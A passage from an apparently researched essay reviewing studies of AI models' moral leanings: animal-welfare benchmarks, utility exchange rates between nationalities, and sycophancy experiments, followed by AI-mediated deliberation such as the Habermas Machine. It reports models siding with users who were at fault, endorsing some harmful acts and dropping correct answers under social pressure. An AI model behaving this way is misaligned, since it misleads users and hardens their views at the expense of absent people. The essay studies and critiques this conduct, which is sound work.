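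The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to the request, so an agent that only tried to please the user would do worse than chance even if it had no hostility to animals. In a second condition, the standing instructions described the travel company as one that favors outings good for people, animals and places. The models then avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often.

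The results also varied widely between similar outings. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They did better on activities that had attracted more public discussion of animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58). That would fit with models picking up their treatment of animals from human writing, though 13 scenarios are too few to be sure. If they do, their answers are least likely to take account of animals the public has overlooked, which are the ones a wider moral circle would have to add.

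*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would give up fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a farming game in which animals kept blocking the route. A driver could run over the animal without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. When the instructions said that morality counted toward the crew's score, without saying what was moral, five of six reasoning models had kill rates below 6%. When the instructions did not mention morality, all six had kill rates above 84%.

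Even the moral instruction was easy to weaken. When the researchers added four lines about how the tractor worked, the kill rate was 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, up from 4%, and 18% for Claude Sonnet 5, up from 3%. An irrelevant passage of the same length made no difference.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. Farmed animals had fared worse in the phrase-completion test, but that test compared them with cats, dogs and dolphins rather than opossums and boars. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior fits this explanation, since it avoided hay bales as carefully as animals and wrote that it did not want to damage the bales. A model can therefore spare an animal without counting its interests, like John, the vegan who thinks animals' interests do not matter.

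The effect of the instructions is mildly encouraging for moral reflection. Models seem to respond when morality comes up, such as when someone asks whether animals matter, but they may never mention the pig's interests to someone who asks for help with a barbecue.

### Do models favor the common good more than people do?

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, in which individuals can gain at the expense of a group. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models gave more altruistic answers than people to the collective action problems. For example, they more often endorsed donating money or helping a competitor.

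The models' answers to the dilemmas were less generous. They favored inaction more strongly than people's answers did, even when acting would help more people. When asked whether to legalize a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models tended to recommend keeping the law as it was. So their answers favored the common good when it required a personal sacrifice, but not reliably when it required a controversial change. Widening the moral circle to include refugees or farmed animals often requires both, because someone has to give something up and a law or custom has to change.

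The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A user who asks "Should I take in a refugee family?" and another who asks "Should I refuse to take in a refugee family?" might both be told "no" and so get opposite advice. The people in the study did not have this bias. Both biases appeared again when the researchers used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the stage of training that turns a text-predicting model into a chatbot. They found strong biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version trained only to predict text. Maier suggests that the biases arose because developers rewarded what they and their users considered good chatbot behavior. The greater altruism may come from similar training, in which case it may reflect raters' preference for generous answers more than whose interests the model counts. A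 model also gives up nothing when it tells someone else to donate. The study did not test whether users follow such advice.

### How many lives for one life?

Asked directly, an assistant will usually deny that one nationality's lives are worth more than another's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that appear only across thousands of choices. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it pick one, repeating each pair 20 times with the order reversed in half of them. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

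*P* = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two outcomes with the same average each win half the time. For lives in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that gives the same utility as a single life in the other.

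By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. This is exclusionary in principle, even though the group whose lives count for less is rich and powerful.

The model's choices may have been less lopsided than the ratio suggests. In an invented example, *a* is 0.2 for both countries, every *σ* is 1, and a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 63% of the time. The two averages then differ by 0.46. Since 0.2 × ln 10 is also 0.46, ten American lives are needed to match one Japanese life. If *a* were 1, the model would have to pick the Japanese life 95% of the time to produce the same ratio. A ten-to-one ratio can therefore reflect either strong favoritism or a slight preference in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are involved.

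The question was also ambiguous. Models were asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, but were not told that the people in the other option would die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and prefer to hear about a rescue where rescues are rarer. In an informal rerun that spelled out who would live and who would die, GPT-4o still favored Japanese lives, but its rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The study's lead author has said that the rates also move much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

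Money is a poor substitute for lives in such tests. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares the value models put on people's time in different countries with national income. A model "overvalues" a country's time if it prices that time higher than income would predict. This may be a sensible way to check whether a model can estimate what people would accept for an hour's work. But a model could match incomes perfectly by pricing a poor person's hour very low, so a perfect match is not evidence of moral fairness.

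### Why survey answers may not predict advice

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that these preferences also appear in answers to open questions. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still stating their own preferences, and choosing a painting is very different from advising a person.

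In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes how models rank outcomes. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either in answer to bare questions or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the order within some categories was much less stable. Between one task and another, the rank of an outcome about animals differed significantly in 34% of cases and that of an outcome about human lives in 24%, compared with 7% for world events such as nuclear war.

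For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate counts lives instead, so this figure does not show how much their ten-to-one rate would change between tasks. It does suggest that a model has no single exchange rate. The bare question, which most surveys use, produced some of the most unusual rankings, so it was not a neutral baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model was the least.

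Trhlik and colleagues also had models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". An earlier audit had found that ChatGPT favored rich Western countries. This may be consistent with GPT-4o's low valuation of American lives, because the two studies tested different things. A model may associate a country with culture and beauty but still choose to save lives elsewhere. The task again affected the results, with all five models leaning more toward poorer countries when writing a video script than when answering a bare question.

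Advice also differs from all these tasks in that the user chooses the topic. A survey makes a model choose whether a chimpanzee or a human should get the medicine. In conversation, the model can list considerations, ask a question or never mention the animal. A model with inclusive opinions may not express them when helping someone plan a hunting trip, and a model with a bias toward one nationality may advise thousands of people without nationality ever coming up.

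Tests of behavior also give conflicting results, so they do not solve this problem on their own. Of the four models given both the travel test and the farming test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on travel and worst on farming. The travel test measures whether a model notices a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the farming test shows the model the animal and the price. When a user leaves someone out, an adviser would need to notice the harm without being told.

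*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces a test that is somewhat closer to advice. Its 26 questions cover situations such as urban planning, research ethics and encounters with fictional species, and a model that refuses to discuss them scores poorly. But a fixed set of questions cannot show how a model responds to a user who says the animals do not matter. To test this, researchers could have users with opposite views ask about the same excluded group, and record whether the model mentions that group's interests to both.

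## Do agreeable assistants reinforce what users already think?

An assistant's own leanings may matter less if it is sycophantic, meaning that it affirms users more than the case warrants. A sycophantic assistant would encourage one user's concern for refugees and another's indifference to them, so it could strengthen both views without favoring either.

### Why assistants agree

Assistants are agreeable partly because developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated replies that approved of their conduct 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved. A model trained on ratings like these will learn to approve more often, whether or not the user deserves it.

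Because human ratings are expensive, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its scores to train the assistant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When a reward model had favored the correct answer, the test added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward model then switched to the user's answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. The user's opinion may have even more influence on moral questions, because they often have no agreed answer.

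The other cause is that the assistant has only the user's account of events. Anthropic measured sycophancy in a sample of Claude users' requests for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kerns, in *Selling Sycophancy*, summarizes Anthropic's explanation for the relationship figure, which is that users pushed back more often (in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% overall) and Claude had only the user's description of the other person.

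A woman who tells an assistant about a quarrel with her sister chooses which remarks to repeat, and the sister is not there to add the rest. Even an assistant with no tendency to please would often side with the woman, because she is right on the facts it has. So some of what looks like flattery may be a reasonable response to a one-sided account.

People outside a user's moral circle are never in the conversation to give their side. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant whether it is fair to prefer tenants who will "fit in". The foreign family he turned down cannot explain how that felt or dispute his reasons, and the assistant will consider their side only if it raises the matter unprompted. An animal could not give its side even if it were present.

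### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three kinds of message. In 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do much more often than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time. The second set was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against all of these writers, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

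The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

The rates for advice requests and harmful acts exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The typical model took a clear position on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a 47% rate means it openly endorsed about one in ten of them. Anthropic's much lower figure is compatible with the 51%, because Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which the writer was at fault, while many ordinary requests for guidance contain nothing to object to.

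Science later published an exchange about the choice of human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng agrees that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy. But in a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not capture how people behave in real relationships, where they flatter each other too. In their response, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online workers as judges. The stricter baseline seems right for a reflection aid, because someone trying to work out whether they wronged somebody needs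 a less partial answer than a friend might reasonably give to comfort them.

### One conflict, different verdicts

A sycophantic model favors whoever is speaking, whereas a model that only had lenient standards would be lenient toward both parties to a quarrel. Klem and Peters (2026) tested for sycophancy in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 Reddit conflicts, each told once by the original writer and once by the other party, whom readers had blamed. The table shows how often each model told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

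| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Three of the four models were about twice as likely to clear both parties in their public apps as in the interface that researchers normally test. DeepSeek's model showed the reverse pattern. Companies add their own instructions to their apps, often to make them warmer, but Klem and Peters could not tell which feature caused the difference. They collected the answers in April and May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

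The test is flawed because the models could only answer that the writer was in the wrong or was not. A model that thought nobody was to blame had to tell both parties they were not in the wrong, and the test would have counted those consistent answers as sycophantic. The two versions of a conflict also differ in the details they give. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out drinking at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went out for a "much-needed" night with coworkers. A human judge who read only one version might also be swayed by it.

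In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 200 Reddit posts twice, first with a request to evaluate the narrator and then as a plain message from the user. When the narrator became the user, the models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts. Changes in the other direction were rare.

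Telling the model about the user's mood made this worse. Saying that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of critical verdicts it withheld by a further 13 percentage points on average. Mentioning distress raised it by 10 points, and even mentioning joy raised it by 8.

Who is being judged may not explain the whole gap, since only the first version asked for an evaluation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that four models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to choose from a list of verdicts. When they received only the story, with no instructions, they did so in 9% of cases and gave no verdict in 21%. People who bring a problem to an assistant usually just tell the story, so they are likely to get a gentler response.

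Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote 2,939 conflicts in small ways. Trivial changes, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when a model judged the same text twice. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27%. These verdicts mostly moved from blaming one party toward shared blame or no blame, and they did not consistently go against the narrator, so describing yourself as a stranger won't reliably get you a harsher or more accurate answer.

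The models also didn't simply accept what narrators said about themselves. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models blamed nobody. When he instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of them switched to blaming him. Adding that the other person had done this kind of thing before shifted blame more effectively, which is worrying because an absent person cannot deny it.

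Some users also keep arguing after they get an answer. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favored a certain answer, without giving any reason. On factual questions, this pressure corrected 40% of wrong answers and made 32% of right ones wrong. On moral questions, both rates were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

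That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. If their first answers were unrelated to the benchmark, pressure toward or away from its answers would work equally well almost by definition. The experiment does show that many of the models changed their moral answers for no good reason. GPT-4o-mini gave up 68% of its initially correct answers, while GPT-4o gave up only 13%. A user who claims that everybody knows that a certain group doesn't matter might therefore get very different responses from two models from the same company.

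### What agreement does to a person in a quarrel

Inconsistent verdicts can do harm because people have followed chatbots' moral advice since the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave conflicting answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed participants one of these answers, then asked for their own judgment. Participants' judgments moved toward the answer they had seen, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most believed they would have judged the same way without it.

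Cheng and colleagues studied more ordinary problems in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

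| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, presumably because people already had firm opinions about them. On the seven-point scales, the live chat made a difference of about one point in how right people felt and half a point in their willingness to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

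These experiments had no neutral comparison group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The 25% is therefore the difference between the effects of an approving chatbot and a disapproving one, and some of it may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. If so, approval reinforced people's views less than the figure suggests. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The results show that a chatbot's stance can change how people see a quarrel, but not that people would have seen it correctly without the chatbot.

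In an exploratory analysis, approving replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. A user could therefore come away with less sense of what the other person wanted or felt, even if the chatbot never criticized that person.

People had trouble noticing the bias. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model did not tell him he was right, but it called his conduct unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants who considered their adviser more objective were also more affected by its approval.

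Warning people does not seem to stop agreeable chatbots from reinforcing what they already think. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and see it as less objective, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make up.

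### How agreement hardens opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran the main experiments on political views, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The three experiments involved 3,285 Americans, some of whom talked with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their opinion. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. The first experiment covered gun control and included a comparison group that chatted about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

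Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. This is better evidence of reinforcement than the studies of personal conflicts, because participants gave their opinions before and after the conversation. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in intelligence and empathy. People who already feel unusually empathetic may see little reason to ask whether they have left anyone out of their moral concern.

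In the third experiment, some versions of an agreeable chatbot gave participants facts that supported their view, while others only praised it. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme opinions, whereas praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing the flattery might therefore make an assistant less pleasant without making it much less polarizing.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how supportive examples could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a person has some initial evidence *d*₀, forms a hypothesis *h*\* and mentions it to a chatbot, which replies with a new example *d*₁. The person then updates their belief in each possible hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

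*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

This works if the chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is. If it draws them from a hypothetical world where *h*\* is true, the examples just reflect the person's own guess, but the person treats them as new evidence.

Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that either 80% or 20% of the newcomers to his town are hostile. He mentions his suspicion to an assistant, and it tells him three stories about hostile newcomers, which may all be true. If he assumes that it picked the newcomers at random, each story multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% figure by four. After three stories the odds are 64 to 1, so he is now more than 98% sure that 80% of the newcomers are hostile.

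Batista and Griffiths also show that the average belief in each hypothesis does not change among people who start with the same evidence. The group as a whole therefore learns nothing, even though individuals become surer of whatever they guessed first.

In one experiment, 557 people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers must be even, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Of those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to give. The GPT-5.1 users' confidence rose about as much as that of people using a chatbot designed to confirm their guesses. Although a moral question has no hidden rule that better examples would reveal, the same process could distort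 partly factual beliefs, such as whether a group is dangerous or an animal suffers.

### Who would choose an aid that disagrees?

Disagreeable chatbots moderated people's opinions in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, so an aid that challenges its users might help, but people may not choose to use it. Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when they had the option. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In studies by Cheng and colleagues, people who had received approval were 13% more inclined to use the same adviser again.

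An experiment that assigns people to a chatbot at random doesn't show what happens when people choose their own. Suppose an agreeable chatbot makes people with exclusionary views 5 points more exclusionary, and a challenging one makes them 10 points less so. If researchers assign half the people to each, exclusion falls by 2.5 points on average. If people choose for themselves and 80% pick the agreeable chatbot, exclusion rises by 2 points on average, even though the challenging one has twice the effect. With these invented numbers, at least a third of people would have to choose the challenging chatbot to keep the average from rising. Those who chose it would probably be people already willing to reconsider, so its effect on everyone else might be smaller than 10 points.

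In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to fix sycophancy, and they call for regulators to require tests for it before a model is released.

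Developers have still made some progress without such a requirement. Anthropic used its findings about personal guidance to train later models, and says sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. But it reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. An assistant that lectures people about their prejudices might soon drive away the users who most need to reflect on them.

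An assistant that challenges users might keep more of them if it did so less often, or asked questions instead of arguing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeable AI with one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of its studies also include an AI that offers counterarguments. Presenting several perspectives deserves more attention because it lets users hear an excluded group's side of a question without first being told they are wrong.

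### From quarrels to excluded groups

None of these experiments measured whether an assistant's agreement makes people more likely to exclude a group from moral concern. The other person in a quarrel is usually a partner, friend or relative whom the user already cares about, and feeling less inclined to apologize to a sister doesn't mean the user has stopped caring about her. The immigration conversations come closer to testing this, but a more extreme opinion on immigration can mean either more or less support for immigrants.

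Assistants might also respond differently to open prejudice, which developers train them to reject. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) tested how easily an instruction to agree could override that training in a Mistral model. Several other models judged much of what it then wrote to be biased. But the test involved no human users, and an explicit instruction to agree is much stronger pressure than a user expressing a prejudice.

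The second half of the study by Li and colleagues, which used 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, gives a better indication. Some were harmless matters of taste, but others contained misinformation or sweeping generalizations. When a model had disagreed with an opinion attributed to a third party, it almost never endorsed the same opinion from a user, but more often found some merit in it. Llama 3.3 softened 47% of its disagreements in this way, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13% for GPT-4o.

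When the model had information that the user had been feeling angry or distressed, it was more likely to take no position. For GPT-4o, anger raised the share of disagreements that ended this way by 63 percentage points. The model might instead talk about a broader, less contentious theme. Someone angry about the immigrants on their street might get sympathy but no discussion of the immigrants.

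## Does AI mediation give excluded parties a place in group decisions?

An assistant that has only the user's account of a quarrel often sides with the user. In a group, other people can supply what one speaker leaves out, and an AI mediator could help by including everyone's views in the conclusion. But people outside a group's concern are often absent from its discussions, and the best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, uses only participants' opinions.

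### How the Habermas Machine works

The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants usually worked in groups of five but never spoke to each other. They communicated only with the system, and each question took about 15 minutes:

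1. Each person privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model uses all the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how much that person would agree with each candidate. This produces a predicted ranking for every participant.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The counting method prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
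5. Participants rank the statements that come out of this process, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements and selects among them in the same way. Participants rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The second model was small and dated, but it had been trained on thousands of real rankings and outperformed a much larger model that had not.

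### What the 2024 experiments found

More than 5,700 people took part. In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator, who was trained and paid a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, which raised their ratings, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so we can conclude little about how the machine would compare with a professional.

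Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but no better at including the minority's view. That comparison left out the criticism stage, which increased the minority's influence in other groups. For those groups, Tessler and colleagues used software to score how far each text agreed or disagreed with a proposal, then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms.

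The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about 8 percentage points on average, where a four-to-one split counts as a lead of 60 points. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not become less divided. But people also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the cause may be the search for a shared statement more than anything special about AI.

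Dissenters gained influence over the text but not over the other participants. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority in this study is whoever disagrees with most of the group, so if four out of five people want to admit more refugees, the extra influence over the text goes to the one who wants to keep them out.

The best evidence about excluded groups comes from an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population. After the mediated discussions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. These are large shifts toward two unpopular groups that could not argue their own case.

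These shifts may not reflect changes in concern. A person can want fewer prisoners because prisons are expensive. Support for encouraging national pride also rose by 15 points, so the assembly did not simply become more cosmopolitan. The study had no comparison assembly without the AI, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They found no reliable link between how far groups moved and whether the AI's statements leaned to one side. This makes steering by the AI a less likely explanation, but it doesn't establish what else moved people.

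### Does it value agreement too highly?

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the Habermas Machine overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

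This objection matters for excluded groups because, on Singer's account, concern widens when people have to justify themselves to others. Users of the Habermas Machine also give reasons, but nobody can question them. A man who writes that foreigners deserve less can see criticism of the group's statement reflected in the next draft without having to defend his view to a foreigner.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people who still disagree may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In the 2026 essay, they add that "common ground" can consist of claims that people accept for the sake of the conversation without believing them deeply. A statement might record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and it is meant as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

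That is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree. It is a less convincing defense of the selection method, which still favors whatever wording the participants are likely to approve. Five people split over welfare for foreigners might all endorse "a fair system that supports those who contribute", which leaves open whether foreigners qualify. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that the method could produce short, bland statements in very large groups.

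The reply also leaves out the loss of direct argument. The essay concedes that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that people can build face to face, though it may let them speak more honestly. The Afghan experiment with an AI facilitator at least put members of rival ethnic groups in the same conversation.

The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. If the participants' opinions are ill-informed or harmful, its statement may be too, so a group that shares a prejudice could receive a well-written version of it. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because the researchers screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments.

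### Only participants receive a ranking

Suppose five citizens vote 3 to 2 against giving foreign residents a housing benefit. If two foreign residents who need it then join the group and vote in favor, the benefit passes 4 to 3, even though no citizen has changed their mind.

The simulated election has the same limit as the first vote. The second model predicts a ranking for each person who wrote an opinion, so it predicts none for the foreign residents if they were not invited. A different counting rule would not solve this, because it would still consider only participants. According to Tessler and colleagues, researchers working on a predecessor of the machine tried several rules, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. The two citizens who support the benefit may argue well for the foreign residents, but they may also misjudge what the residents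 need, or give way on the benefit to get something else they want.

In this example, the foreign residents gain a place in the decision without entering anyone's moral circle. That may protect them better than sympathy would, since it doesn't depend on the citizens' goodwill. But somebody has to decide to invite them, and a group that gives foreigners no weight has little reason to. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* describes an answer in principle from discursive ethics, an approach to morality that draws on Habermas and holds that the people affected by a decision are entitled to present their own interests. The Habermas Machine lets the organizers choose who takes part, so it leaves out much of what made the approach promising for outsiders.

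Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a decision may affect far more people than take part in it, and they hope AI can narrow this gap by making much larger discussions possible. They describe a system that would seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten and find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. A discussion that large could easily include foreign residents. But if all 1,000 participants were citizens who split the same way as the original five, they would reject the benefit by 600 to 400.

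Foreign residents might also be at a disadvantage after joining. According to the essay, language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. Their votes could then count equally but misrepresent their preferences. One proposed remedy is to show participants their predicted rankings and let them make corrections.

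### Speaking for those who cannot take part

In the same essay, Tessler and colleagues quote Habermas's ideal that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". Inviting everyone who can contribute would clearly include foreign residents, but it would still leave out young children, people not yet born and animals, who cannot contribute, or at least not in the form of a written opinion.

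A language model could write an opinion on behalf of excluded parties, or the system could give them a predicted ranking that counts as a vote. The opinion would affect the decision only if it persuaded someone who can vote. Counting the ranking as a vote avoids this problem, but the designers would first have to decide how many votes to give. In a town with 4,000 people and two million chickens, one vote for all the chickens would have almost no effect, while one vote each would let them outvote the people. Choosing a number in between requires a judgment about how much a chicken matters, which may be the question the group met to discuss.

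It would also be hard to check whether the model was representing excluded parties accurately. Researchers can compare a simulated foreign resident with real ones, and they can ask older children what they want. They can observe which conditions an animal seeks out or avoids, but that isn't enough to determine how the model should represent it on a farming bill. Nobody can check a prediction about people who will live in 2150. Without evidence to check against, the opinion would depend heavily on the model's own leanings, and models can treat the same animals very differently from one task to the next.

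*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a tool that speaks for absent people during a three-day assembly of 19 students, who were recommending ways to make their campus more sustainable. Students in an earlier assembly had struggled to play absent people convincingly. The tool transcribed the discussion and had GPT-4o invent three people whom the decision might affect, each with a biography, so it did not speak for any real person who was unable to attend. It then generated what each invented person would dispute in the conversation and what they would find missing.

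The students liked the tool, and several took the invented people's problems seriously. One said that Tony, a small business owner, did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Some groups put questions about costs to small businesses on their list for an expert panel, though they left out most of the questions the tool had suggested. After the first day, students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability (an average of 5.53, up from 4.84). But they had also spent the day in other discussions, and there was no comparison group, so the tool may not have caused the change.

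The most common invented people were business owners and maintenance staff, and the organizers could have invited real ones. Fulay and Roy did not ask any real owners or staff whether the tool had represented them well. One student worried that it could become an easy substitute for bringing in different people, which would leave those people worse off than before.

The instructions also determined who got the empty chair. They suggested other members of the university, people in the Boston area and others affected by its policies, and they required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. That requirement made sense for a group of environmentalists. But future generations have perhaps the most at stake in climate policy, and a tool with these instructions is more likely to produce a skeptical local resident than someone who hasn't been born yet.

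### Dividing money among people who are absent

Charity decisions nearly always concern people or animals who are not present. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI facilitator affects such decisions, in two experiments with 879 participants and $7,200 of real donations. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss by text how to divide money among three charities from a pool of nine. Each member proposed a division before and after the discussion. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

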